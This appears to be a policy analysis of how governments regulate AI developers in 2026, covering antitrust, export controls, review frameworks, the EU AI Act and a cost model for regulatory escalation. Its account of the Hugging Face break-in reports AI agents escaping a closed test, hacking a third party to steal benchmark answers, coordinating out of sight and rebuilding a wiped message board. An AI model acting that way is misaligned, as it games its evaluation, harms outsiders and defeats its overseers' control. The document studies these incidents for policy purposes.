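| Claude and OpenAI | One of several leading model developers | Its own models |
| iPhone and xAI | Large share of smartphones, especially in the US | An ordinary app in the App Store |

In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, Caffarra (2024) doubted that European authorities could soon use competition law against AI companies, because they would first have to prove significant market power in a young industry. The Commission has since partly avoided this problem by acting to stop Meta and Google from extending their power in the older markets of messaging, phones and search into AI. It didn't have to show that either company dominated AI itself. The same approach would not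 work against a developer whose only strength is an unusually good model.

The harm to other people also differed. Hundreds of millions of people use WhatsApp and Android, so closing either to rival assistants can limit their choice of assistant. Few people outside OpenAI would have noticed whether its engineers could use Claude. The harm in the Windsurf case was in between, because customers suffered but could move to another coding tool within days.

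Geography may also explain some of the pattern. The regulators' cases are all European, apart from Brazil's, and the disputes left to contracts and courts are all American. American law gives companies more freedom to refuse a rival. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court declined to use antitrust law to force a telephone company to share its network properly, partly because telecoms regulators were already dealing with the problem. AI developers have no such regulator in the United States. An American developer whose assistant was excluded from WhatsApp would therefore have had a harder time challenging the exclusion there. But Windsurf would probably have lost in the EU as well, since Anthropic had several strong competitors.

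A developer whose model is well ahead for six months could still ruin a dependent customer before anyone proved that the developer had lasting market power. Forcing the developer to supply rivals indefinitely would be excessive, and might discourage companies from offering access at all. A milder rule would require developers to give notice before cutting off a customer. EU rules from 2019 required online marketplaces to give most sellers 30 days' notice before closing their accounts. A similar rule for AI models would have given Windsurf several more weeks to find other suppliers, without requiring a regulator to set a price or decide who was right. It would need an exception for security emergencies so that developers could cut off attackers immediately.

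## How governments have intervened over dangerous models

When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, nearly all of the harm fell on the two companies and Windsurf's customers, and the dispute was over in six weeks. It is harder for regulators to stay out of disputes about dangerous models, because most of the people at risk have no contract with any developer and nobody bargains for them. How cautious each developer is also depends on how cautious its rivals are, so an order against one company may send its customers to a rival without making anyone safer.

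Suppose engineers notice something odd during a test. Stopping the test would cost their company $2 million. Continuing carries a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the company $5 million and other people $50 million. The company's expected loss from continuing is $0.5 million, so it saves money by continuing. If it had to count everyone's losses, the expected loss would be $5.5 million and it would stop. Competition strengthens the incentive to continue, because a delay costs the company more when a rival is about to release a better model.

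OpenAI's staff faced a decision somewhat like this in June 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber work. The models ran in a closed environment and could install software only through an internal server. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in that server and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They then identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test's answers, broke in using stolen credentials and further flaws, and took the answers from its database.

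Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that most of the activity came from a research model used only inside OpenAI, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, took part in some of it. The agents had turned the software server into a message board, where they shared technical information and coordinated without human direction.

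| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 13 May | OpenAI's agents use two hijacked Hugging Face accounts to probe the site |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing systems and copy four private code repositories |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
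| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

OpenAI disclosed the June alert in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The report mentioned a stolen credential in May, but an independent researcher in Germany later found that the agents had also tested the site for weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. He thinks catching the agents in May could have prevented the July attack. His view benefits from hindsight, but OpenAI had at least one clear chance to stop the test and didn't take it.

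Hugging Face shut the intruders out by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, KQED reported. It had already told the FBI by the time OpenAI called, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, which refused because their filters couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run.

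OpenAI and Hugging Face never had much of a public dispute. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to models for cyber defence and worked with it on the investigation, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. But the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, whose owners had no part in this cooperation. A regulator that waited for one developer to complain about another would have had no complaint to act on.

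Outsiders also had to wait 36 days after OpenAI's first announcement for its full report. Within days of the announcement, other AI executives were demanding more information, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike and asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. OpenAI chose the reviewers and the publication date, and later admitted some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them.

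American authorities mostly sought information. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states wrote to OpenAI. The coalition had 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). Alabama opened an investigation later that month. California's attorney general also opened one, and he may be in a stronger position because OpenAI had signed a binding agreement with his office in 2025 that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It is uncertain whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the break-in. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the Institute for Law & AI found it far from clear that this one qualified.

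In August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI took this most expensive step itself, and its rivals had no duty to do the same.

### Ten days from a voluntary review to a ban

Federal officials had intervened over new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before the July break-in, and they took several more steps afterward.

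| Federal action in 2026 | Legal basis | Duration | Effect on rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review order, 2 June | Presidential order to agencies, voluntary for developers | Open-ended | Could cover any developer whose model passes a secret threshold |
| Export controls on Anthropic, 12 June | Export control law | 18 days | Their own models stayed on sale |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | A request | Until July | Gained a little time, while chosen partners got early access |
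| Review framework, 4 August | The June order | Up to 30 days for each model | Seems to leave out open-weight models |
| White House accord, 29 September | None, since it is a pledge | Open-ended | Six companies agreed to set standards together |
| Statement on incident reporting, October | Described as a national security duty | Open-ended | Addressed to the whole industry, with no stated penalty |
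| Demands from the FTC, 14 October | Consumer protection law | Continuing | OpenAI and Anthropic received them first |

President Trump scrapped a Biden-era requirement that developers share safety test results with the government (Axios, *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*). His order of 2 June then brought back some government testing but made it voluntary. It gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A model that passed a certain threshold would count as a "covered frontier model", and its developer could let the government examine it before release. The government would have access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners did. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence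 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order was mild, but it gave developers little certainty. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, points out that officials have no deadline for responding and have to share their results only "as appropriate". Developers can also do little to challenge a designation when the standard behind it is secret.

On 12 June, when the review process was still unwritten, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only three days earlier (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

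The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon had told officials that researchers had found one that unlocked the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. If Anthropic was right, switching off two models removed little of the danger. One source told Axios that an agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks might have made the controls unnecessary.

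Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account of the legal basis. In its letter, the Commerce Department cited its existing power to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an existing rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. It applied them in new ways, treating the model itself as a controlled technology and use of the model over the internet as an export. The department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the power to control such access. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

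On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he withdrew all the controls on 30 June, saying that officials had evaluated the risk that the models would be diverted. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to actively look for security risks and deal with them, among other things.

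Officials had moved from the mildest form of intervention to nearly the harshest in ten days, without waiting to see whether the voluntary review would work. One argument for moving that fast is that if the jailbreak was as serious as they feared, attackers could have used it within hours, and a successful attack can't be undone. The ban also won concessions quickly. However, it affected American users, who were not its target, and for two weeks it barred some of Anthropic's own engineers from a model whose safeguards needed fixing. A temporary order to repair the flaw, with a date for review, might have worked about as well, but no law gave the department that intermediate option.

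### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

The government intervened in a similar but milder way with OpenAI. On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, only a small group of partners known to officials would get it at first. It released the model widely in July. Sam Altman called the process very productive, and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision to release.

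A request like this has no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products. Ayres and Braithwaite's "benign big gun" also relies on the threat of severe penalties to get companies to cooperate, but they wanted companies to know the next step in advance, and OpenAI could hardly have known what would happen if it refused.

The government had been negotiating over who could use GPT-5.6, but the more dangerous events involved a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so reviewing products just before launch would not have caught them. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged agents in an internal test on 27 June, the day after the company announced the limited release.

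The framework that officials presented to leading companies at the White House on 4 August only partly closes this gap. The administration decided not to publish it, so *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) relies on people familiar with the talks and on other reports. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though one source said officials had not clearly defined either phrase. Developers may submit a model for review for up to 30 days, ideally when it is almost ready for launch. Limits on staff access during the review would reduce the developer's internal use of the model for up to a month, but the developer may already have been using earlier versions for much longer.

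Officials may also lack the staff to do the reviews well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has an annual operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs $84 million to carry out the administration's AI plan, according to Axios.

### A pledge, a task force and subpoenas

After the break-in, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, and the administration turned to promises. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a short accord. It commits the companies to four layers of control:

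- internal monitoring of models during training and use
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed

The companies also promised to prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Unlike the August review, this promise covers training as well as release. But it has no penalties, and it doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a move in the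 opposite direction from June, when he had ordered at least some government scrutiny of new models.

The accord might still be useful if it leads to something firmer. It leaves open the possibility of putting the four steps into law, but it sets no date for deciding and no criteria for judging whether it has failed. It is a weak first step compared with Australia's scheme for ozone-depleting chemicals.

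On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Andrew Ferguson of the FTC is one of his deputies. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, welcomed the appointment but said nobody knew what authority Clayton would have, or whether it would extend to reviewing the most advanced models.

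Within weeks the task force was using tougher language. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through its public website. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the task force then called reporting and fixing such incidents a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty for companies that failed to do so. Clayton said that a developer is responsible if its product hacks someone, and that officials were considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter includes the question of whether the law should require reporting. For now, the duty seems to have little basis beyond the government's statement that it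 exists.

On 14 October, the FTC formally ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It is investigating whether the companies broke the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which long predates AI models. National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* suggests the FTC could argue that a developer acted unfairly by failing to contain an agent that could foreseeably cause harm, or that it deceived people by overstating its safeguards. The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

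Consumer law doesn't fit well because the best-known victim was another technology company. The demands may also discourage openness. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted attention partly because they reported what their agents had done, and a developer that never searched its records would have had less to report. A safe harbor, a legal provision that protects defined conduct from liability if stated conditions are met, could reduce this problem. For example, Congress could bar regulators from using a prompt and complete report as evidence against the company that filed it. The company should still have to compensate anyone its agents hurt, or it would have less reason to contain them.

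### The European sequence

The European Union had decided most of its steps before the summer's incidents happened. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which include assessing and reducing serious risks. The sequence usually runs like this:

1. **Code of practice.** Developers can sign a code that explains how to meet their duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.
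2. **Information request.** Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and set a deadline.
3. **Evaluation.** If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.
4. **Required measures.** Under Article 93 it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also make a developer's own promises binding.
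5. **Fines.** A developer that breaks its duties or obstructs the earlier steps can face a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

The Commission sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, less than a month after it gained the power to do so, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One group of requests covered safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The safety requests followed the summer's incidents, but officials described them as a first step for the industry in general, so no company's rivals gained an obvious advantage.

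The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in November that the Commission still had no overall picture of how many incidents had occurred or which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Even with a duty to report incidents, developers can't report those they have missed, which is a good reason to make evaluation the next step.

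By early December the Commission was still at the second step. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reported that Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations of both companies to open that month or in January, while the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' answers. More than four months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, whereas the entire dispute in Washington over Anthropic's models had lasted 18 days.

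The Commission's legal position is also uncertain. Some lawyers say that the Act covers only models already on the market, and the main model in the break-in was not on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model escaped and affected the EU market. A court may have to decide whether that interpretation is right. If it isn't, the EU has much the same gap as the American review, and its law doesn't apply to some of the most dangerous models until after they have done damage.

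Still, developers seem to take seriously what the Commission can do next. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies told the Commission about their incidents before announcing them, and before its enforcement powers had begun. This is modest evidence that a legal power with a set start date can change behaviour before anyone uses it.

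### Three referees and three bills

In the United States, the leading developers and several members of Congress want to replace the summer's ad hoc measures with a permanent oversight body. Axios found that Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman all support independent testing, want the United States to take the lead, and want the rules to apply only to the few models that could cause a catastrophe. They disagree mainly on who should have the final say.

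Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | Who would judge the models | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's aviation-style agency | Federal officials | Block a release from the agency's first day |
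| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Review models voluntarily at first, and perhaps later decide which can be sold |
| Altman's international forum | A US-led group of countries | Certify countries and companies, and limit access to models and markets for those that don't comply |
| FRONTIER Act | A federal regulator, with licensed private assessors in the July text | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
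| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | Require approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Block dangerous models, and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to Amodei's agency. An agency that must approve each model has leverage over the developer, who can't sell the model until it answers the agency's questions. But the agency could also become a bottleneck, especially on a budget like the existing testing center's. And if models need approval only for release, the research model that attacked Hugging Face would not have been reviewed.

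Under both Hassabis's plan and the FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan and a Republican co-sponsor, people outside government would do much of the checking. In the Act's July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*), licensed organisations would assess the largest developers' safety policies, monitoring and responses to the risks they find. The bill defines catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Under Hassabis's plan the industry would fund the body, so developers would have more influence over it than over licensed assessors who answer to a federal agency.

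The SAFE AI draft would reach furthest into developers' internal work. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have seen the June alert and asked for the test to stop, though they would have needed the expertise to understand it and a clear right to object. The draft would also make developers liable for harm their models cause to third parties without being instructed to. In the example of the $2 million test, the company would then have to count the $50 million of harm to others, which would make stopping cheaper than continuing. Liability works less well when a disaster costs more than the company owns.

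The draft is also the only one of the three proposals that directly addresses the pace of AI development. A federal limit on how fast capabilities may grow would bind all covered developers at the same time, without the antitrust exemption in the Schiff–Banks bill. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, whereas Amodei's warning was about the next six to twelve months.

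No American statute alone can stop a developer in another country from continuing while American companies wait. Altman's forum addresses that problem, but it would take the longest to build because other governments would have to accept American leadership of a body that could cut them off from advanced models. Some would probably prefer to support their own developers.

### Secrecy and favouritism

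A regulator with the power to stop a model within hours can use it on the wrong model or to punish a company it dislikes. Critics of the American interventions make both complaints, which are hard to check because of secrecy.

The June order against Anthropic was not public when the company announced it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) observed that outsiders could not tell why officials had chosen Anthropic over other developers, which led some people to suspect a connection with an earlier dispute. In February 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any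 restrictions.

Anthropic's court challenges have had mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any developer that runs and updates its own models has a similar ability, so this reasoning gives officials wide discretion over whom to exclude. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

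Smaller developers have a different complaint. Only a handful of companies attended the August briefing, where they learned things about the framework that their competitors did not. Companies that make open-weight models told Nolan they could not tell whether they were allowed to submit their models. Avoiding the delay of a review may help smaller developers catch up, but customers may start to prefer models that look government-approved, even though the White House says it does not approve anything. The exclusion also seems odd as a safety measure, since the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials fall outside the framework.

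Critics with different politics object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually wants fewer rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Trahan wants a civilian agency whose work the public can see and question.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). That may be correct in law, but it does not answer the complaint, because a second agency might have noticed that the order would shut out American users too. The administration defends the wider framework mainly by saying that it is voluntary, which is less convincing now that companies have seen what happened to Anthropic in June.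 Altman said on CNBC that "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast" if developers are not confident in their safety claims.

A better defence of some secrecy is that publishing the details of a jailbreak could help attackers use it, and publishing the exact test could help developers train models to score just below the threshold. Neither risk requires officials to hide which kinds of models they cover, how long a review lasts, or who gets early access.

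The evidence of favouritism is weaker than the evidence of secrecy. OpenAI also had to delay a model, and the FTC sent demands to both companies. Anthropic was treated more harshly in June, but its models, unlike OpenAI's, were already on sale when officials heard about the jailbreak. Amazon's role is a separate concern, because it supplies Anthropic with computing power and also builds AI models, which gave it reasons both to protect the company and to compete with it. Officials who act on one company's warning about another should at least test whether other models, including the informant's, have the same weakness.

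Mayer Brown suggests a more regular way to use the same export powers. Once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a temporary control that covers every model with those features. Developers would know the threshold in advance, and a company subject to the control could point to any rival that officials had overlooked. Officials would still need a faster power for the first emergency, before they know what threshold to set. An order under that power could expire after a fixed period, perhaps 14 days, unless officials gave the company written reasons and a court or a second agency agreed to extend it.

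## When the gentle steps should be shortened or skipped

American officials banned Anthropic's models within days, while the European Commission was still asking questions months after the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator deciding where to start has to weigh the drawbacks of a gentle step, including any harm that continues in the meantime, against the chance that it will make a firm step unnecessary.

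### A test with invented numbers

Suppose a gentle step costs c1, takes t1 months and ends the dispute with probability q. A firm step costs c2, takes t2 months and always ends the dispute. The dispute does h in harm each month until it ends. The costs include everyone's losses, not just the companies', and are in the same units as h, such as millions of dollars.

A regulator that starts gently pays c1 + h·t1 whatever happens. If the gentle step works, nobody has to bear the cost of the firm step, which is c2 + h·t2. If it fails, the regulator needs the firm step as well. Starting gently is therefore better when

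c1 + h·t1 < q(c2 + h·t2)

In the table, the gentle step costs 1, and the firm step costs 20 and takes two months.

| Harm a month | Length of gentle step | Chance it works | Cost of trying it | Expected saving | Better start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 0.5 | 4 | 10.5 | Gentle |
| 1.8 | 6 months | 0.5 | 11.8 | 11.8 | Tie |
| 5 | 6 months | 0.5 | 31 | 15 | Firm |
| 5 | 1 month | 0.5 | 6 | 15 | Gentle |
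| 5 | 1 month | 0.2 | 6 | 6 | Tie |

Officials will rarely know the monthly harm exactly, but if a six-month gentle step works half the time, they only have to judge whether the harm is above or below 1.8. If the monthly harm is above 4.75, the firm step is the better start even when six months of talks are certain to succeed, because it would end the harm four months sooner.

When the harm is 5, cutting the gentle step to one month makes it worthwhile again, unless the shorter deadline reduces its chance of success to 0.2. Officials who shorten a deadline should therefore ask companies for less. Four weeks may be enough for companies to admit an evaluator or preserve their records, but is probably too short for them to agree on a testing standard.

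Officials can also prepare the firm step while the talks continue. In the last row of the table, starting gently and starting firmly each cost 30 on average. If officials spend the month of talks preparing an order, only one more month of work remains when the talks fail, and the average cost of starting gently falls to 26. The preparation is worthwhile if it costs less than 4. Preparing the order may also make the talks more likely to succeed, since the companies can see that it is coming.

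### What the calculation leaves out

Harm may grow while the parties talk. If it stays at 0.5 a month, even a full year of talks is a sensible start, because the average total cost is 17.5, compared with 21 for acting firmly at once. If harm starts at 0.5 a month but doubles every four months, the average total cost rises to about 34 with a year of talks, but stays at about 21 with firm action at once.

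A small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. If each month of delay carries a 0.2% chance of losing 1,000, it adds 2 to the expected monthly harm, which alone exceeds the break-even point of 1.8. This average also understates the problem when nobody can repair the loss. A regulator that acts too late on an excessive fee can still order a refund, but it can't recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

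Firm steps can be mistakes too. Suppose an order has a 30% chance of being unjustified and would do damage of 50 if it were. This adds 15 in expected damage to the firm step and raises the break-even harm from 1.8 to 3.3. A firm step also doesn't always end the dispute, since a court may suspend or overturn it, as BT's long appeal over call charges showed.

The test is most useful for finding out what officials disagree about. Two officials may agree that talks have an even chance of success but disagree about whether to hold them, because one estimates the harm at 0.5 a month and the other at 5. They would do better to investigate the harm than to argue about whether regulators should be gentle.

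### How much changes during the climb

A regulator that takes every step in turn may end up ruling on an obsolete product. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the usual measure of how fast AI is changing, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model would complete half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 130.8 days since 2023, or a little over four months.

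Suppose a regulator spends three months on meetings, three on guidance, six on an endorsed code and twelve on a binding decision. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles six times over those 24 months, and models at the end can complete tasks 64 times as long as at the start. The next table applies the same rate to some shorter processes.

| Process | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
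| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ofcom's time limit for deciding an access dispute | 4 | 1 | 2 times |
| The EU's emergency order on WhatsApp, from the opening of the case | 6 | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| Delay before most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect | 18 | 4.5 | 23 times |
| The full climb | 24 | 6 | 64 times |

With METR's more exact doubling time of 130.8 days, growth over 24 months is about 48 times. With its slower rate for the whole period since 2019, one doubling every 196.5 days, it is about 13 times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves changed much more. A 10% error in the 130.8 days would put 24-month growth between about 34 and 74 times.

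The pace may also be rising. In a November report on Anthropic, METR concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same 24 months would span twelve doublings.

These figures measure how much AI changes during a procedure, not how dangerous it becomes. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained, have success criteria that a computer can check, and mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Danger also depends on what the tasks are, who can use the model, how good its safeguards are and how well its possible targets defend themselves. A model that can complete tasks twice as long may help defenders as much as attackers, but danger can also jump within a single doubling if a model becomes able to do one harmful thing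 that its predecessors could not.

AI companies' internal figures are also rising, but they are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. His argument is a good reason not to read a time horizon as a forecast of catastrophe, but a success rate that doubles in seven months would still make a two-year-old ruling out of date.

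A regulator should therefore use doubling times to decide how often to check its evidence. It needs evidence about harm to decide how severe a measure should be.

### The case for starting higher

A regulator has the clearest reason to skip gentle steps when the harm would be irreversible. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an irreversible decision only if they can stop it beforehand. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can never recover every copy, whereas a regulator can usually lift a short pause without much lasting damage.

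A pause is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to learn something. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, and a month's delay causes a loss of 5. If tests during that month would catch the danger four times out of five, the delay avoids an expected loss of 16. If they would catch it only one time in five, the delay avoids an expected loss of 4 and isn't worthwhile.

Experts disagree widely about how likely such losses are. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, adds that most people even in the AI safety community think such extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away. But the regulator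 in the test would pass the break-even point at a 0.2% monthly chance of losing 1,000, or only about 1.2% over six months, so it could conclude that six months of talks were too long without agreeing with Christiano. This reasoning applies only if the dispute affects the risk. Acting quickly in a dispute over an AI shopping assistant, for example, would not help prevent a catastrophe.

Gentle steps also work badly when the company has information that officials need. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's concern is reasonable, and METR could at least disclose which conclusions depended on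 redacted material. But outsiders, including officials who had only the public report, could not judge the evidence. A regulator with a legal power to demand the full version, and a duty to keep it secret, could have read it without helping Anthropic's rivals. This would skip the gentle steps for disclosure but leave the company free to continue its work.

Sometimes the company doesn't know enough either. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been misusing and wiped their message board. Within days of the tests restarting, the agents had built a new board. A regulator that had accepted OpenAI's fix would have relied on a sincere assurance that was soon wrong, and would have needed someone to check the system again the following week.

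Some companies also gain by stalling. If a developer earns an extra 3 for each month it carries on, six months of talks earn it 18, so it comes out ahead even after a fine of 15. The test treats the chance of success as fixed, but a company like this will attend every meeting and refuse to agree at the end. A regulator could reduce the incentive to stall by counting any eventual penalty from the day the talks began. If that is impossible, it should estimate the chance of success from what the company stands to gain rather than from how polite it has been.

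### The case for restraint

Regulators have often misjudged new technologies. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that the American government's light regulation of the early internet has held up fairly well. It contrasts this with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an attempt to get ahead of home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost immediately. It also argues that heavy regulation of nuclear energy has probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power could have prevented. A regulator that counts only the accidents it stops will miss harms like these.

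AI rules have already become outdated in the same way. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that lawmakers wrote many thresholds for dangerous models before reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models get much of their ability from training after the initial, most expensive stage, so many of the thresholds would not have covered them, even though they were among the best available.

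A threshold can also catch too many companies. Ball expects the cost of a given AI capability to fall roughly tenfold in a year, so one that costs $1 billion to build today would cost about $10 million in two years. A rule meant for a few rich developers could then cover startups that can't afford to comply. Ball would regulate frontier companies instead of particular models, because a company's identity changes more slowly than its products. This would also let a regulator examine a company's internal models, like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

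Early rules may also entrench the largest companies. A certification process that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. If the requirement later proves unnecessary, the large developer has some reason to defend it. Winter and Bullock warn that regulation is harder to change than people expect.

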